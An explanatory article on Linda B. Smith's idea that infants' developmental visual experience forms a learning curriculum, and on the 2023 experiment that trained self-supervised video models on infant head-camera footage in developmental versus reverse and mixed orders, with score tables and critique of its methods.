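# Linda B. Smith's work on curriculum learning with infant egocentric videos

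## Smith's idea of a developmental curriculum and the recordings behind it

Research on curriculum learning with infant egocentric videos examines whether the order in which babies see things helps them learn to see. Researchers train computer-vision models on video from cameras that babies wore on their heads, starting with the youngest babies, and compare the result with training in other orders. The idea comes from Linda B. Smith, a developmental psychologist at Indiana University Bloomington who studies how infants and toddlers come to recognise objects and learn their names. According to Brackney's *We Can Learn a Lot from Babies*, she joined the university in 1977 and has been elected to the National Academy of Sciences. Smith, Sheybani, Hansaria and two colleagues presented the central experiment in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their paper, *Curriculum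 Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, reported that models did best when the youngest infants' video came first.

Egocentric video is video from the wearer's viewpoint, here from a camera on an infant's head. Self-supervised learning means training a model to predict or match parts of unlabelled data, so nobody tells it that a frame contains a cup. The training program might hide most of a clip and score the model on how well it fills in the missing patches, or take two frames from the same minute and train the model to give them similar internal codes. This suits the study of babies, since nobody labels what they see frame by frame either.

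That first, label-free training is called pretraining. Researchers then test the model on a separate task, called a downstream task, such as sorting videos of toys into cats, cups and trucks. They usually freeze the model and train only a simple classifier on top of it, so a good score depends mostly on what the model learned during pretraining.

Curriculum learning means training a model on data in a chosen order, whereas most training programs shuffle their data. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued in 1993 for "starting small", the idea that a network may learn a hard domain better if it begins with simple input or a limited memory. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave curriculum learning its name in modern machine learning, with models that begin on easy examples and move to harder ones. In most such work someone has to decide which examples are easy, but in Smith's version the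 order comes from the infant's growing body.

### Why each age has its own training set

Smith and Slone's *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (2017) starts from the fact that a person sees only what is in front of them. A room may contain a cat, a clock and a parent's face, but a baby who cannot turn over sees only what its head is facing. Posture, location and movement therefore determine the baby's visual data, and all three change greatly in the first two years. Rolling over, reaching, crawling and walking each open what Smith calls a gate to a new class of experience.

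The following year, in *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning*, Smith, Jayaraman and colleagues added that development closes off some visual experiences as well as opening up others. Newborns have poor acuity and can do little with their bodies, so they see mostly what caregivers put close to them, which is often the caregiver's own face. Crawlers can go to a distant object and inspect it, but they see the floor while crawling and have to stop and sit up to see anyone. Toddlers who can sit steadily and use their hands hold objects close because their arms are short, so a single object fills the view and hides the clutter behind it. Each age supplies its own training set, and the sets arrive in much the same order for every typically developing child. Smith's view differs from the account of infant learning that she and her co-authors take from Elman, in which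 younger and older learners face the same data and differ only in how much of it they can process.

None of this establishes that the sequence matters. Smith's best human evidence that it might matter comes from babies born with cataracts. Surgeons remove the cataracts within months, and many visual abilities catch up. But despite a lifetime of seeing faces afterwards, these people have a permanent deficit in configural face processing, the ability to tell faces apart by their overall arrangement rather than by single features. Smith and colleagues estimate that they missed about 270 hours of mostly close, frontal faces as babies, assuming 15 minutes of faces per waking hour and 12 waking hours a day for three months. A later paper from the same laboratory puts total waking time in those months at 720 hours, which would reduce the estimate to 180 hours.

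The usual explanation is that the brain loses plasticity. Smith's is that the child no longer gets the same visual experience, because a four-month-old with new sight behaves like a four-month-old and no longer spends hours gazing at a face held close. The cataract cases can't separate the two explanations, because the child's brain and behaviour have both matured by the time of the operation. A computer model could help, since researchers can change its training data while keeping its learning machinery the same.

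Smith and Slone also propose a reason why seeing faces early might affect how infants process other objects. Everything a person sees is processed by the same early layers of the visual cortex. If close faces tune those layers first, they will already have shaped the layers that process later objects, such as cups and tractors. Deep networks have a similar layered structure, so the argument also applies to them, at least in outline. In 2017 Smith and Slone wrote that they "strongly suspect" the order matters, but the 2018 paper still listed this among its open questions.

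### What Smith wants machine learning to take from this

Smith and Slone address their 2017 essay to machine-learning researchers. Their main example is a two-year-old who sees one green tractor working in a field, hears its name, and from then on recognises red tractors, antique tractors and ride-on mowers, but not backhoes. Computer vision at the time needed many examples of each category. Smith and Slone suggest that researchers vary the structure of training sets as well as the algorithms, and study how early learning constrains later learning. They acknowledge that critics had attacked ordered training sets in the neural-network models of the 1980s as a form of cheating, and they concede that a machine that needs no such tutoring is arguably more powerful. They don't promise that the approach will win competitions, but they expect it to yield new principles of learning.

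In 2017 Smith co-authored *Iterative Machine Teaching*, a machine-learning paper led by Weiyang Liu. The group built an "omniscient teacher", an algorithm that has access to the learner's internal state and uses it to pick the next training example, and ran it on head-camera images from children playing with toys. The sequence it picked resembled the gradually changing one the children had experienced and looked nothing like random sampling. The paper calls this partial confirmation, which seems right because the resemblance is qualitative and concerns order within play sessions of about ten minutes, whereas the developmental curriculum unfolds over months.

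Her later talks put more weight on the learner's own role. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, summarises her case for "self-generated learning", in which a brain learns from experience and then produces the behaviour that shapes its next experience. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), she gave three principles at NeurIPS in 2023: the learner controls the input, the curriculum is constrained, and data come in episodes of connected experiences. She proposed that rapid learning needs an alliance between the mechanisms that generate the data and those that learn from it. Experiments with recorded video cannot fully test this claim, because a model that receives a baby's footage gets the baby's curriculum but has no control over what comes next.

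### The Homeview recordings

The footage comes from Homeview, a corpus that Sheybani and colleagues describe as 500 hours of head-camera video from 101 infants aged 2 to 24 months. The infants wore the cameras at home during ordinary life, with no experimenter present.

*An edge-simplicity bias in the visual input to young infants* (Anderson, Candy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Smith's laboratory made such recordings of very young babies. At a first visit, the researchers showed parents how to fit the camera directly above the infant's nose so that it did not wobble. Families then took home two to four charged cameras and recorded up to six hours while the baby was awake. Each camera weighed two ounces, ran for one to three hours, and recorded 30 frames a second with a field of view of 69 degrees horizontally and 42 vertically.

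A head camera does not record where the eyes point. *Contributions of head-mounted cameras to studying the visual environments of infants*, by Smith, Yu and colleagues, treats this as more a conceptual problem than a technical one, because what the camera measures has to match the research question. It probably does for broad statistics of scenes, since people moving about freely tend to look with eyes and head aligned, and Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that even three-week-olds rarely keep their gaze at the edge of the view. The errors should matter little over thousands of frames, but they would matter a lot in determining which of two toys a baby was looking at.

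The camera also records a much sharper image than a young infant sees. To check how much this distorts their results, Anderson and colleagues filtered the images to imitate the vision of an eight-week-old, removing fine detail and reducing contrast and colour. The share of infant images they classed as simple changed by less than one percentage point. Infants' blurrier vision therefore does not invalidate the edge measurements, but a model trained on the raw video still gets sharper images than the baby saw.

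### What changes as infants grow

Other people are in view about as often for newborns as for two-year-olds, but the part of the person in view changes with age. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, analysed over 72,000 scenes from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. They found that faces were present for 15 minutes of every waking hour at the youngest ages and 5 minutes at the oldest.

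Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith (2016), in *From faces to hands*, extended the age range to two years, with 143 hours of recordings from 34 infants, sampled at one frame every five seconds. They found that faces were frequent early on and hands were frequent later, and that the hands were mostly touching objects at every age. *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime* (Nikolov, 2026), from outside the group, describes the decline in faces as the general finding of home recordings and as steepest in the first four months, although most of the studies it cites for this come from Smith's laboratory.

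The objects in view also change with age. At 8 to 10 months, infants tend to look at cluttered scenes from a distance. After the first birthday, one held object dominates the image for a few seconds at a time.

These are changes in content, but the 2023 experiment depended more on spatial simplicity (images with few edges) and temporal slowness (a view that changes little from moment to moment).

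Anderson and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on edges. They compared 25,000 images from ten infants aged 3 to 13 weeks with 25,000 from ten adults, mostly recorded at home in the same community. For each image they measured how few edges it had, how much those edges shared one orientation, its overall contrast, and how much of the contrast was in coarse rather than fine detail. Individually, the four measures barely distinguished infant images from adult images, but they combined differently in the two sets. A clustering algorithm sorted the infant images into three groups. The group with few edges at few orientations contained 73% of the infant images, and 52% of the adult images met the same criteria.

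Human coders looked at the images that were both simple and high in visibility. Over 80% of the infants' images showed windows, doors, walls or light fittings, compared with 30% of the adults' images. Such views lasted an average of 19 seconds for infants and 14.5 seconds for adults. By the paper's estimate, a baby has seen 528 hours of simple scenes by three months of age.

It is less clear whether infants or their caregivers produce this bias. In the laboratory, young infants prefer to look at bold patterns with few edges, and Anderson and colleagues think the same preference is at work at home. But someone else decides where a six-week-old lies. The baby may slowly turn towards a window, or may just stare contentedly at one already in view and not fuss to be moved. Either would count as the infant shaping the input, though the second only weakly. AIhub reports that Smith's team found the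 same preference for simple patterns among babies in Chennai, India, so the bias may not be limited to one town in the American Midwest.

In *Infant egocentric scene statistics are simpler*, McAdams, Colwell and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 100,000 images, 95% of them taken indoors, from 96 infants aged 1 to 24 months and 20 adults. Scenes were simplest in the first year, with low edge density and little variety in edge direction. They grew more complex between 12 and 24 months, a change that an infant-adult comparison alone cannot show, but remained simpler than the outdoor photographs that vision scientists have long used as standard "natural scenes". The study supports Smith's account with a much larger sample of infants, but it treats the first year as a single block, while the 2023 experiment compares ages within that year.

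The evidence on speed is more limited. Sheybani and colleagues state that young infants' visual experience is substantially slower than that of older infants, citing an earlier analysis by four of the same five authors. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* project page describes the earliest months as long stretches of faces, ceilings and other large, stable things, until sitting, reaching and crawling bring quicker changes centred on objects. The difference is one of degree, since *Slow Change*, a frame-by-frame study of 12- and 30-month-olds playing with toys, found that their views also changed continuously but in tiny steps.

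### Why earlier models could not test the order

Researchers had trained models on children's video before 2023. In the best-known attempt, *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) used SAYCam, a collection of about 500 hours of video from three children, recorded for an hour or two each week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They cut each child's video into short episodes and trained a model to identify which episode a frame came from. Simple classifiers on top of the frozen models recognised everyday objects well, sometimes better than a model trained on a standard collection of labelled photographs.

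That showed that a child's view contains enough to learn from. It did not test whether order matters, because each model trained on all of one child's ages mixed together. It also did not cover the first six months, when faces are most frequent and, if Smith is right, the most important learning happens. One advantage of SAYCam over Homeview is that it follows the same children over time, whereas a developmental order built from Homeview has to combine recordings from different babies at different ages.

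Newer collections are larger but don't include younger infants. BabyView, which *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) calls the largest naturalistic corpus of its kind, has more than 800 hours of video from 31 children, again starting at 6 months. Homeview is smaller, but the 2023 team used 41 hours of its video from infants between two and four months old.

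## The 2023 experiment: training models on infant video in different orders

Sheybani and colleagues trained copies of the same model on the same infant video in different orders, then tested how well each copy could tell one action or object from another. Any difference between two copies must therefore come from the video, its order or chance. The team also asked whether mixing video from all the ages together would work just as well.

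### The video

The team picked three age groups from Homeview. The youngest infants were two to four months old (ten infants, 41 hours) and had little control over their posture. The middle group was six to eight months old (ten infants, 42 hours) and was learning to sit, crawl and use objects. The oldest infants, at 10 to 12 months (nine infants, 40 hours), could sit steadily and were beginning to walk. No infants were five or nine months old, so the groups differ more than they would if the age ranges had no gaps between them.

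The experiment also used two comparison sets. One was 25 hours of video from adults aged 18 to 71, who wore the same camera at home. The other was an age-mixed set. The paper describes this set as 13 hours "from each infant", but the longest recording from any infant in the experiment is just over ten hours, so it must mean 13 hours from each age group, or about 39 hours in all.

Each training stage used 1.45 million frames, or just under thirteen and a half hours of video at 30 frames a second. Every group supplied the same number of frames, so quantity can't explain any advantage of the youngest infants' video. The team divided each set into three parts and ran each condition three times, with a different part and a different random seed each time.

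This guards against a result that depends on one lucky stretch of footage, but it also means that each run drew on few babies. The frames were consecutive and came from recordings the team had joined end to end. An average infant contributed about four hours, so a run probably included three or four of the babies in each group.

### Three models that learn without labels

The main model, VideoMAE, learns by filling in missing pieces of video. It comes from Tong, Song and colleagues' *VideoMAE* (2022). A training example is a clip of 16 frames, each 224 pixels square. The program cuts the clip into small cubes, two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, which gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 cubes, and hides 90% of them. An encoder, the part that researchers later keep and test, processes the 157 or so that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, then takes the encoder's output and predicts the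 pixels of the hidden cubes. The training loss is the average squared error of those predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p \in \Omega}\left|I(p) - \hat{I}(p)\right|^2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of hidden cubes, $I(p)$ is the true content of a cube and $\hat{I}(p)$ is the model's prediction. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn regularities in how things look and move, such as how an arm's edge usually continues into a hidden area.

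The model is trained with 90% of each clip hidden because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If less were hidden, the model could often copy a missing patch from the frame before. For the same reason, Tong and colleagues hide the same positions in every frame, so that a motionless object behind the mask stays hidden for the whole clip. They found that this "tube" masking worked slightly better than hiding cubes at random and much better than hiding whole frames. Sheybani and colleagues kept the 90% ratio but write only that the hidden pieces were randomly chosen, so it is unclear whether they also kept the tubes.

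They used a standard version of VideoMAE but halved the encoder from 12 layers to 6 to save computing time. Each stage's footage yielded 90,000 clips, 81,000 for training and 9,000 for checking progress. At 16 frames each, the clips account for almost all of the 1.45 million frames, so they must be about half a second long and nearly consecutive. VideoMAE therefore learns from very short movements and doesn't have to relate moments ten seconds apart.

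The other two models relate distant moments, but their inputs are single frames, which contain no information about motion. JEPA-TT ("through time") predicts a description of a frame instead of its pixels. The team adapted it from I-JEPA, a method for still images that Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*.

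In I-JEPA, an encoder turns the visible part of an image into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor uses this to predict the representations of several hidden blocks. A second encoder computes the target representations of those blocks, and the loss is the squared distance between the predictions and the targets. The second encoder's parameters are a slowly moving average of the first's, which helps prevent collapse, where a network predicts perfectly without learning anything because it gives every image the same representation. In JEPA-TT, the visible part and the hidden blocks come from two different frames, 10 to 30 seconds apart.

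SimCLR-TT works by comparison. The original SimCLR makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it, and trains a network to give the copies similar representations and to keep different images apart. Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022), in *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning*, replaced the altered copies with frames close together in time. A child turning a cup then supplies the variation that a programmer would otherwise have to invent. They found that such pairs improved the recognition of object categories considerably. *Simulated Cortical Magnification Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2025) gives the loss for a pair of frames $i$ and $j$ as, in slightly simplified notation:

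$$\mathcal{L}(z_i, z_j) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

The $z$ terms are the frames' representations, "sim" measures how closely two of them point in the same direction, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The sum runs over the other frames in the batch. The loss falls when the two paired frames become more alike or when frame $i$ becomes less like the rest of the batch.

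Aubret and colleagues paired frames half a second apart in their tests on toy videos. Sheybani and colleagues again paired frames 10 to 30 seconds apart, because closer frames in home video are often nearly identical. They used a convolutional network, ResNet-18, for SimCLR-TT and a vision transformer for JEPA-TT, so the comparison covers two kinds of architecture and three kinds of training task.

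### Orders, stages and tests

Every VideoMAE run had three stages of 5,000 steps each. At each step, the program computed the loss on a batch of clips and adjusted the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. The team used plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every parameter, whereas many newer optimizers adapt it for each one. The parameters carried over from one stage to the next, and only the video changed.

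In developmental order, the model trained on the youngest infants' video, then the middle group's, then the oldest's. In reverse order, it trained on the oldest group's video first and the youngest's last. An age-mixed model trained on the mixed set at all three stages. An adult-first model trained on adult video, then on video from the middle and oldest infants.

These runs were short, at 15,000 steps. Tong and colleagues trained VideoMAE on a single data set for 132,000 steps, nearly nine times as many, although the number of clips per step may differ. Sheybani and colleagues say they weren't trying to build competitive models, so the scores are useful for comparing one order with another but are weak evidence of how much a model could eventually learn from infant video.

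After each stage, the team froze the encoder and tested it on three labelled video datasets. The first was a ten-class subset of Something-Something V2, which contains short first-person clips of people performing basic actions with everyday objects. It is the closest of the action tests to what an infant sees, and it depends heavily on motion. UCF101 has 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 activities, such as playing the flute or riding a horse, and a model can do well on it from still frames alone. Toybox has 4,320 clips of 360 toys from 12 categories. Each clip shows a toy moving in one of 12 ways, so the dataset can test whether a model recognises the object or the movement.

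The team used two scoring methods. One was a linear classifier, a simple program trained to label each clip using weighted sums of the numbers in the frozen encoder's representation of it.

The other method, nearest-neighbour scoring, involves no further training. For each clip, the program finds the labelled clip with the most similar representation and checks whether the two labels match. This is harsher in one respect, because it counts every feature, including irrelevant ones such as the colour of a carpet, which the linear classifier can learn to ignore.

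### The scores

With the linear classifier, developmental order scored highest on all three collections and reverse order scored lowest. The team shows those scores in charts but gives exact figures for the nearest-neighbour test on two of the collections. The table shows the percentage of clips whose nearest neighbour had the correct label, averaged over three runs.

| Training order | Something-Something, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | UCF101, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
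|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 14.90 | 21.33 | 21.80 | 19.29 | 22.27 | 24.19 |
| Age-mixed | 11.67 | 16.53 | 20.70 | 12.53 | 17.33 | 22.81 |
| Adult-first | 10.47 | 14.30 | 19.10 | 12.31 | 15.75 | 21.71 |
| Reverse | 10.07 | 10.70 | 17.70 | 10.70 | 10.64 | 20.83 |

An untrained model with random parameters scored 10.10% on Something-Something and 10.67% on UCF101. The first score is about what guessing would give with ten equally common classes. Guessing among UCF101's 101 classes would give only about 1%, so even a random network must preserve enough colour and layout to match some clips. The baseline for both tests is therefore about 10%.

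By the end of training, the ranking was the same on both tests. Developmental order finished 4.10 points ahead of reverse order on Something-Something and 3.36 points ahead on UCF101. It led the age-mixed model by 1.10 points on Something-Something and 1.38 on UCF101. Averaged over the two tests, its lead over reverse order was about three times its lead over mixed ages.

People training vision models usually mix all the data together and wouldn't ordinarily present it in reverse order. Compared with mixed training, the natural order gained a little over one percentage point. The paper reports averages without any measure of spread, and with three runs per condition, a gap of that size could easily be noise.

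Developmental order does better under more lenient scoring. When the team counted a clip as correct if any of its five nearest neighbours had the right label, developmental order scored 59.60 on Something-Something, against 55.97 for mixed ages and 51.80 for reverse order. The corresponding UCF101 scores were 39.17, 36.06 and 33.11. Developmental order led mixed ages by more than three points on both tests, about half its lead over reverse order. The proportions were similar with ten neighbours. The advantage over mixed ages is therefore probably real, but its size depends on the scoring method.

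The differences were much larger early in training. After 5,000 steps on the youngest infants' video, the model scored 14.90 on Something-Something and 19.29 on UCF101. After the same number of steps on the oldest infants' video, it scored 10.07 and 10.70, no better than an untrained network. Another 5,000 steps on the middle group's video barely changed these scores. The model trained in reverse order made almost all of its improvement in the last third of training, on the youngest infants' video.

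The reverse-order model still ended at 17.70 and 20.83, whereas a fresh model scored 14.90 and 19.29 after a single stage on the youngest infants' video. The first 10,000 steps, on the older infants' video, seem to have prepared the network in some way that didn't show up in the nearest-neighbour test until later.

The developmental model, by contrast, was slowing down. It gained only 0.47 points on Something-Something in its last stage, while the age-mixed model gained 4.17 and the reverse-order model gained 7.00. The slower starters were still catching up when training stopped, so the experiment largely measures how quickly each model improves early in training.

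### How fair the comparisons are

The comparison between developmental and reverse order is the cleanest because both models trained on all three age groups for the same number of steps and saw the middle group second. The stage 1 scores suggest that developmental order doesn't win just because it ends with the oldest infants, whose views of hands and objects look most like the test videos. The developmental model was already well ahead before it had seen any video from the oldest infants, and a model trained only on that video had learned nothing measurable.

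Three age groups can come in six orders, and the team tried only two. It did not train a model on video from the youngest infants, then the oldest, then the middle group, or on the youngest infants' video for all three stages. The experiment gives good evidence for starting with the youngest infants, but very little about whether the later stages have to follow the order of development.

The comparison with mixed ages has a different problem. A developmental run uses three separate sets of about 13 hours each, or about 40 hours of distinct video. The age-mixed set is about as large in total, but the paper does not state whether a mixed run used a new part of it at each stage or reused the same 13 hours. The paper says that each run used a different part, and the results chart uses the same label three times for the mixed condition, which both suggest reuse. If so, the age-mixed model was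 trained on a third as much distinct video as the developmental model, which could explain some or all of the one-point gap.

This doubt doesn't apply to the stage 1 comparison, because every model had seen the same amount of video by then. Models trained on the youngest infants' video scored 3.23 points higher on Something-Something and 6.76 points higher on UCF101 than those trained on the age-mixed set. Sheybani and colleagues have released their training code, so a group with access to the recordings could rerun the full comparison with equal amounts of distinct video.

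The descriptions of the adult condition are also inconsistent. The text describes training on adult video first, then on video from the middle and oldest infants, and a table of training losses matches this. But the labels on the main results chart show adult video at all three stages. The text is more likely to be right, because the table supports it. If only the first stage used adult video, the condition differs from developmental order only in that stage, and replacing the youngest infants' video with adult video lowered scores by 2.70 points on Something-Something and 2.48 on UCF101. If all three stages used adult video, the scores compare infant video with adult video and don't show whether order matters.

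Going by the paper's text, adult video was also a better start than the oldest infants' video. After a second stage on the middle group, the adult-first model reached 14.30 on Something-Something, while the reverse-order model reached 10.70. So results don't simply get worse as the camera wearer's age increases. However, the adult set had only 25 hours of video, too little for three separate 13-hour parts, so the three adult runs must have shared some footage.

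### The same test with JEPA-TT and SimCLR-TT

To check that the result wasn't peculiar to VideoMAE, the team repeated the comparison with its other two models, testing them on recognising Toybox objects and on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Developmental order again beat reverse order in both models, but by a smaller margin. Sheybani and colleagues suggest that this is because JEPA-TT and SimCLR-TT process single images, so the pace of the video affects them only through the similarity between frames 10 to 30 seconds apart.

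SimCLR-TT tended to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training footage that were no use elsewhere. The team therefore added conventional image alterations and cut each stage to 1,500 steps, so its results aren't directly comparable with VideoMAE's. Reverse order was worse for all three models, but only VideoMAE was also trained on footage with the ages mixed, so only its results provide any evidence that the natural order beats mixing.

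## Why the youngest infants' video helps, and when the advantage shrinks

Models that started with the youngest infants' video did better within their first 5,000 training steps, so any explanation must cover how that video affects an untrained network. Sheybani and colleagues measured how strongly each batch of video affected the model's parameters, then trained again with the age groups matched for speed and simplicity. They concluded that the advantage comes from slow, simple views. But in their follow-up tests, the advantage shrank with a different optimizer or longer training, which weakens their comparison with critical periods in human vision.

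### The size of the learning signal

For each batch of clips, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The gradient norm is the overall size of that list. For one layer of the network it is:

$$\left\| \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial \Theta} \right\|_2$$

Here $B$ is the number of clips in the batch, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on clip $i$, and $\Theta$ is the layer's parameters. The double bars denote the norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The team tracked this norm in the last layer of VideoMAE's encoder. In the first stage, the youngest infants' video produced a larger norm than video from the oldest infants, video from adults, or the age-mixed video.

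In plain stochastic gradient descent, each step changes the parameters by the gradient times a learning rate. A larger gradient norm therefore means a longer step, but not necessarily a better one. For example, multiplying the loss by ten would make the norm ten times larger without adding anything to learn. Joshi and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, note that when training data have labels, a large gradient norm indicates a difficult example.

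The formula also averages the gradients before measuring their size, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel out. A large norm can come from large errors or from clips whose gradients point in similar directions. Similar gradients seem plausible for clips that look much alike, but the team did not separate the two causes. They warn that the norm varies with the architecture, optimizer and training task, and they kept all three fixed when comparing ages.

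### Removing the differences in speed and simplicity

To find out what gave the youngest infants' video its advantage, the team repeated the experiment with three altered versions of the data. In the first, each sample was a single frame, so nothing moved at any age. In the second, they kept only frames in which about 6% of the pixels lay on an edge, according to the Canny edge detector, a standard program that finds sharp changes in brightness. The third applied both restrictions. The team trained models on each version in developmental and reverse order.

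Single frames and simpler frames each raised the gradient norm in both orders. Matching speed, edges or both narrowed the gap between the orders in gradient norm and test scores. This is good evidence that speed and simplicity account for much of the advantage, but the results appear only in charts, so it is harder to tell how much.

Single frames lowered scores on Something-Something, whose action categories depend on motion. So a larger gradient norm went with worse learning, at least for that task.

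The matched sets probably still differed in content, with more faces in the youngest infants' frames and more hands and held objects in the oldest infants'. If so, faces mattered less to these scores than one might expect from Smith's earlier writing. But choosing frames by their edges also changes their content, since a frame with few edges is more likely to show a wall than a shelf of toys.

The team removed motion from the video of every age group rather than slowing down the older infants' video. They also tried different frame rates, which change how far the view moves between frames. Developmental order kept its advantage, but the frame rate changed for all ages together. A more direct test would train one model on the parts of the oldest infants' video with the least motion and another on the parts of the youngest infants' video with the most.

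A separate analysis, which used no neural network, suggests that speed helps explain the advantage of the youngest infants' video. The team cut the video into patches the size of VideoMAE's cubes, each spanning two frames. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the set of patterns that best reconstructs the data when added together in varying amounts. The patterns looked like moving edges. Explaining 95% of the variance took 12 patterns for the youngest infants' video and 33 for the oldest infants'.

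With patches from single frames, the two ages were indistinguishable, so the extra patterns in the older infants' video must describe change between frames. When nothing moves, the second frame is a copy of the first and needs no extra patterns. VideoMAE has to fill in cubes of exactly this size, so the youngest infants' video gives it a simpler prediction task. The analysis does not show that their video is also spatially simpler, at least within small patches, so the evidence for that comes mainly from the edge-matched training.

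### Why slow and simple video might help

Sheybani and colleagues propose that slow, simple video provides many similar views of the same object. A baby sees the same cup many times, whereas a photograph collection shows many different cups once each. Early in training, this repetition might stabilise the representation of an object and keep it distinct from others.

They take the idea from Joshi and Mirzasoleiman, who studied contrastive learning, the kind of training SimCLR uses. For two images $i$ and $j$, they define a distance:

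$$d_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\left\| x - x' \right\|$$

Here $x$ is a randomly altered view of $i$, $x'$ is one of $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such views. They proved that the most useful images are those whose views are closest on average to the views of other images in the same class. In experiments, they could discard 20% of the images in one standard collection and 40% in two others without hurting later classification. The images worth keeping were mostly easy ones, which for that reason contribute least when training uses labels.

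Joshi and Mirzasoleiman's work differs from the infant study in two ways. They chose which images to keep but did not test their order, and their theory concerns similarity between different members of a class, such as two dogs, whereas a baby gets many views of one dog. The infant effect was also larger in VideoMAE, which never compares views, than in SimCLR-TT, the contrastive model. One might expect the reverse if the mechanism worked mainly by matching similar views. An easier prediction task seems a better explanation for VideoMAE, though the proposed mechanism may still apply to SimCLR-TT.

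Slowness learning is an older idea that concerns the learner more than the video. It trains a model to give similar representations to moments close in time. Pixels change quickly as a head turns, but the objects in a room usually stay the same from one second to the next, so the model tends to represent the objects rather than the fast changes in pixels. JEPA-TT and SimCLR-TT both use a form of slowness learning, while VideoMAE does not.

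Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (ICLR 2026). They extracted about 64 million frames from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of head-camera video from 931 people. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so they used a gaze-prediction program to estimate where each wearer was looking and cropped the frame around that point. They then trained contrastive models to match crops taken within a few seconds of each other, and compared them with models that matched two altered copies of the same crop.

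The table shows average accuracy in percent on four kinds of recognition task. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. The time windows are the ones the team chose for each network in its main comparison.

| Task | ResNet-50, same moment | ResNet-50, within 3 s | ViT-B/16, same moment | ViT-B/16, within 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 45.96 | 46.94 | 48.52 | 48.17 |
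| Fine-grained category | 34.94 | 38.42 | 50.05 | 51.48 |
| Individual object | 57.88 | 67.00 | 64.62 | 68.58 |
| Scene | 40.26 | 42.95 | 36.53 | 39.84 |

Slowness learning helped most with recognising an individual object from a new angle or against a new background, where it added nine points in one network and four in the other. It helped little with recognising ordinary categories, and made the transformer slightly worse at it. This makes sense because a few seconds of video show several sides of one mug but rarely a second mug.

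In a result closer to the infant experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that models recognised objects better when the team paired only crops from the same fixation, leaving out the fast eye movements between fixations. That fits the claim that calmer input is better. The study supports learning from slowly changing video, but it does not show that slow video should come first, because the team did not vary the video's order. The video also came mostly from adults, and the team leaves infants' experience to future work.

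### A slow start in reverse order

The training losses show how the models in the 2023 experiment fell behind. This table gives the drop in VideoMAE's loss during each stage, multiplied by 100.

| Training order | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 4.15 | 4.18 | 3.17 |
| Age-mixed | 0.62 | 2.82 | 3.42 |
| Adult-first | 0.22 | 1.59 | 2.86 |
| Reverse | 0.21 | 0.019 | 2.32 |

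In reverse order, the model barely learned anything for 10,000 steps. Its loss began to fall properly only when the youngest infants' video arrived.

Drops in loss on different videos are hard to compare because some footage is easier to fill in. The developmental and reverse-order models can be compared in the second stage, when both trained on the middle group's video. During that stage, the developmental model's loss fell by 4.18 and the reverse-order model's by 0.019, about 220 times less. The middle group's video was clearly learnable, but only by a network that had already begun to learn.

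The reverse-order model seems to have been stuck on a plateau, where the loss is nearly flat and short steps make little progress. The oldest infants' video doesn't seem to have damaged it, because it did learn in the third stage and ended with better test scores than a fresh model had after one stage on the same age group. The age-mixed model also started slowly, then learned faster in the last stage than the developmental model did. The youngest infants' video seems to get a network off the plateau quickly, and mixed video does the same more slowly.

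### A different optimizer and more training

If short steps were the problem, an optimizer that adjusts its own step size should help. Adam, the best-known one, updates each parameter $\theta$ roughly as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_t$ is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, $v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient doubles, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the step stays almost the same. If an age group's video helps only because it produces larger gradients, it should lose most of its advantage.

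With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, developmental and reverse order reached comparable scores on recognising Toybox objects. Sheybani and colleagues write that the qualitative pattern did not change with a different optimizer, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The reverse-order model finished with the lower training loss, but they rightly don't treat this as evidence for reverse order, because that model's last stage used the youngest infants' easier video.

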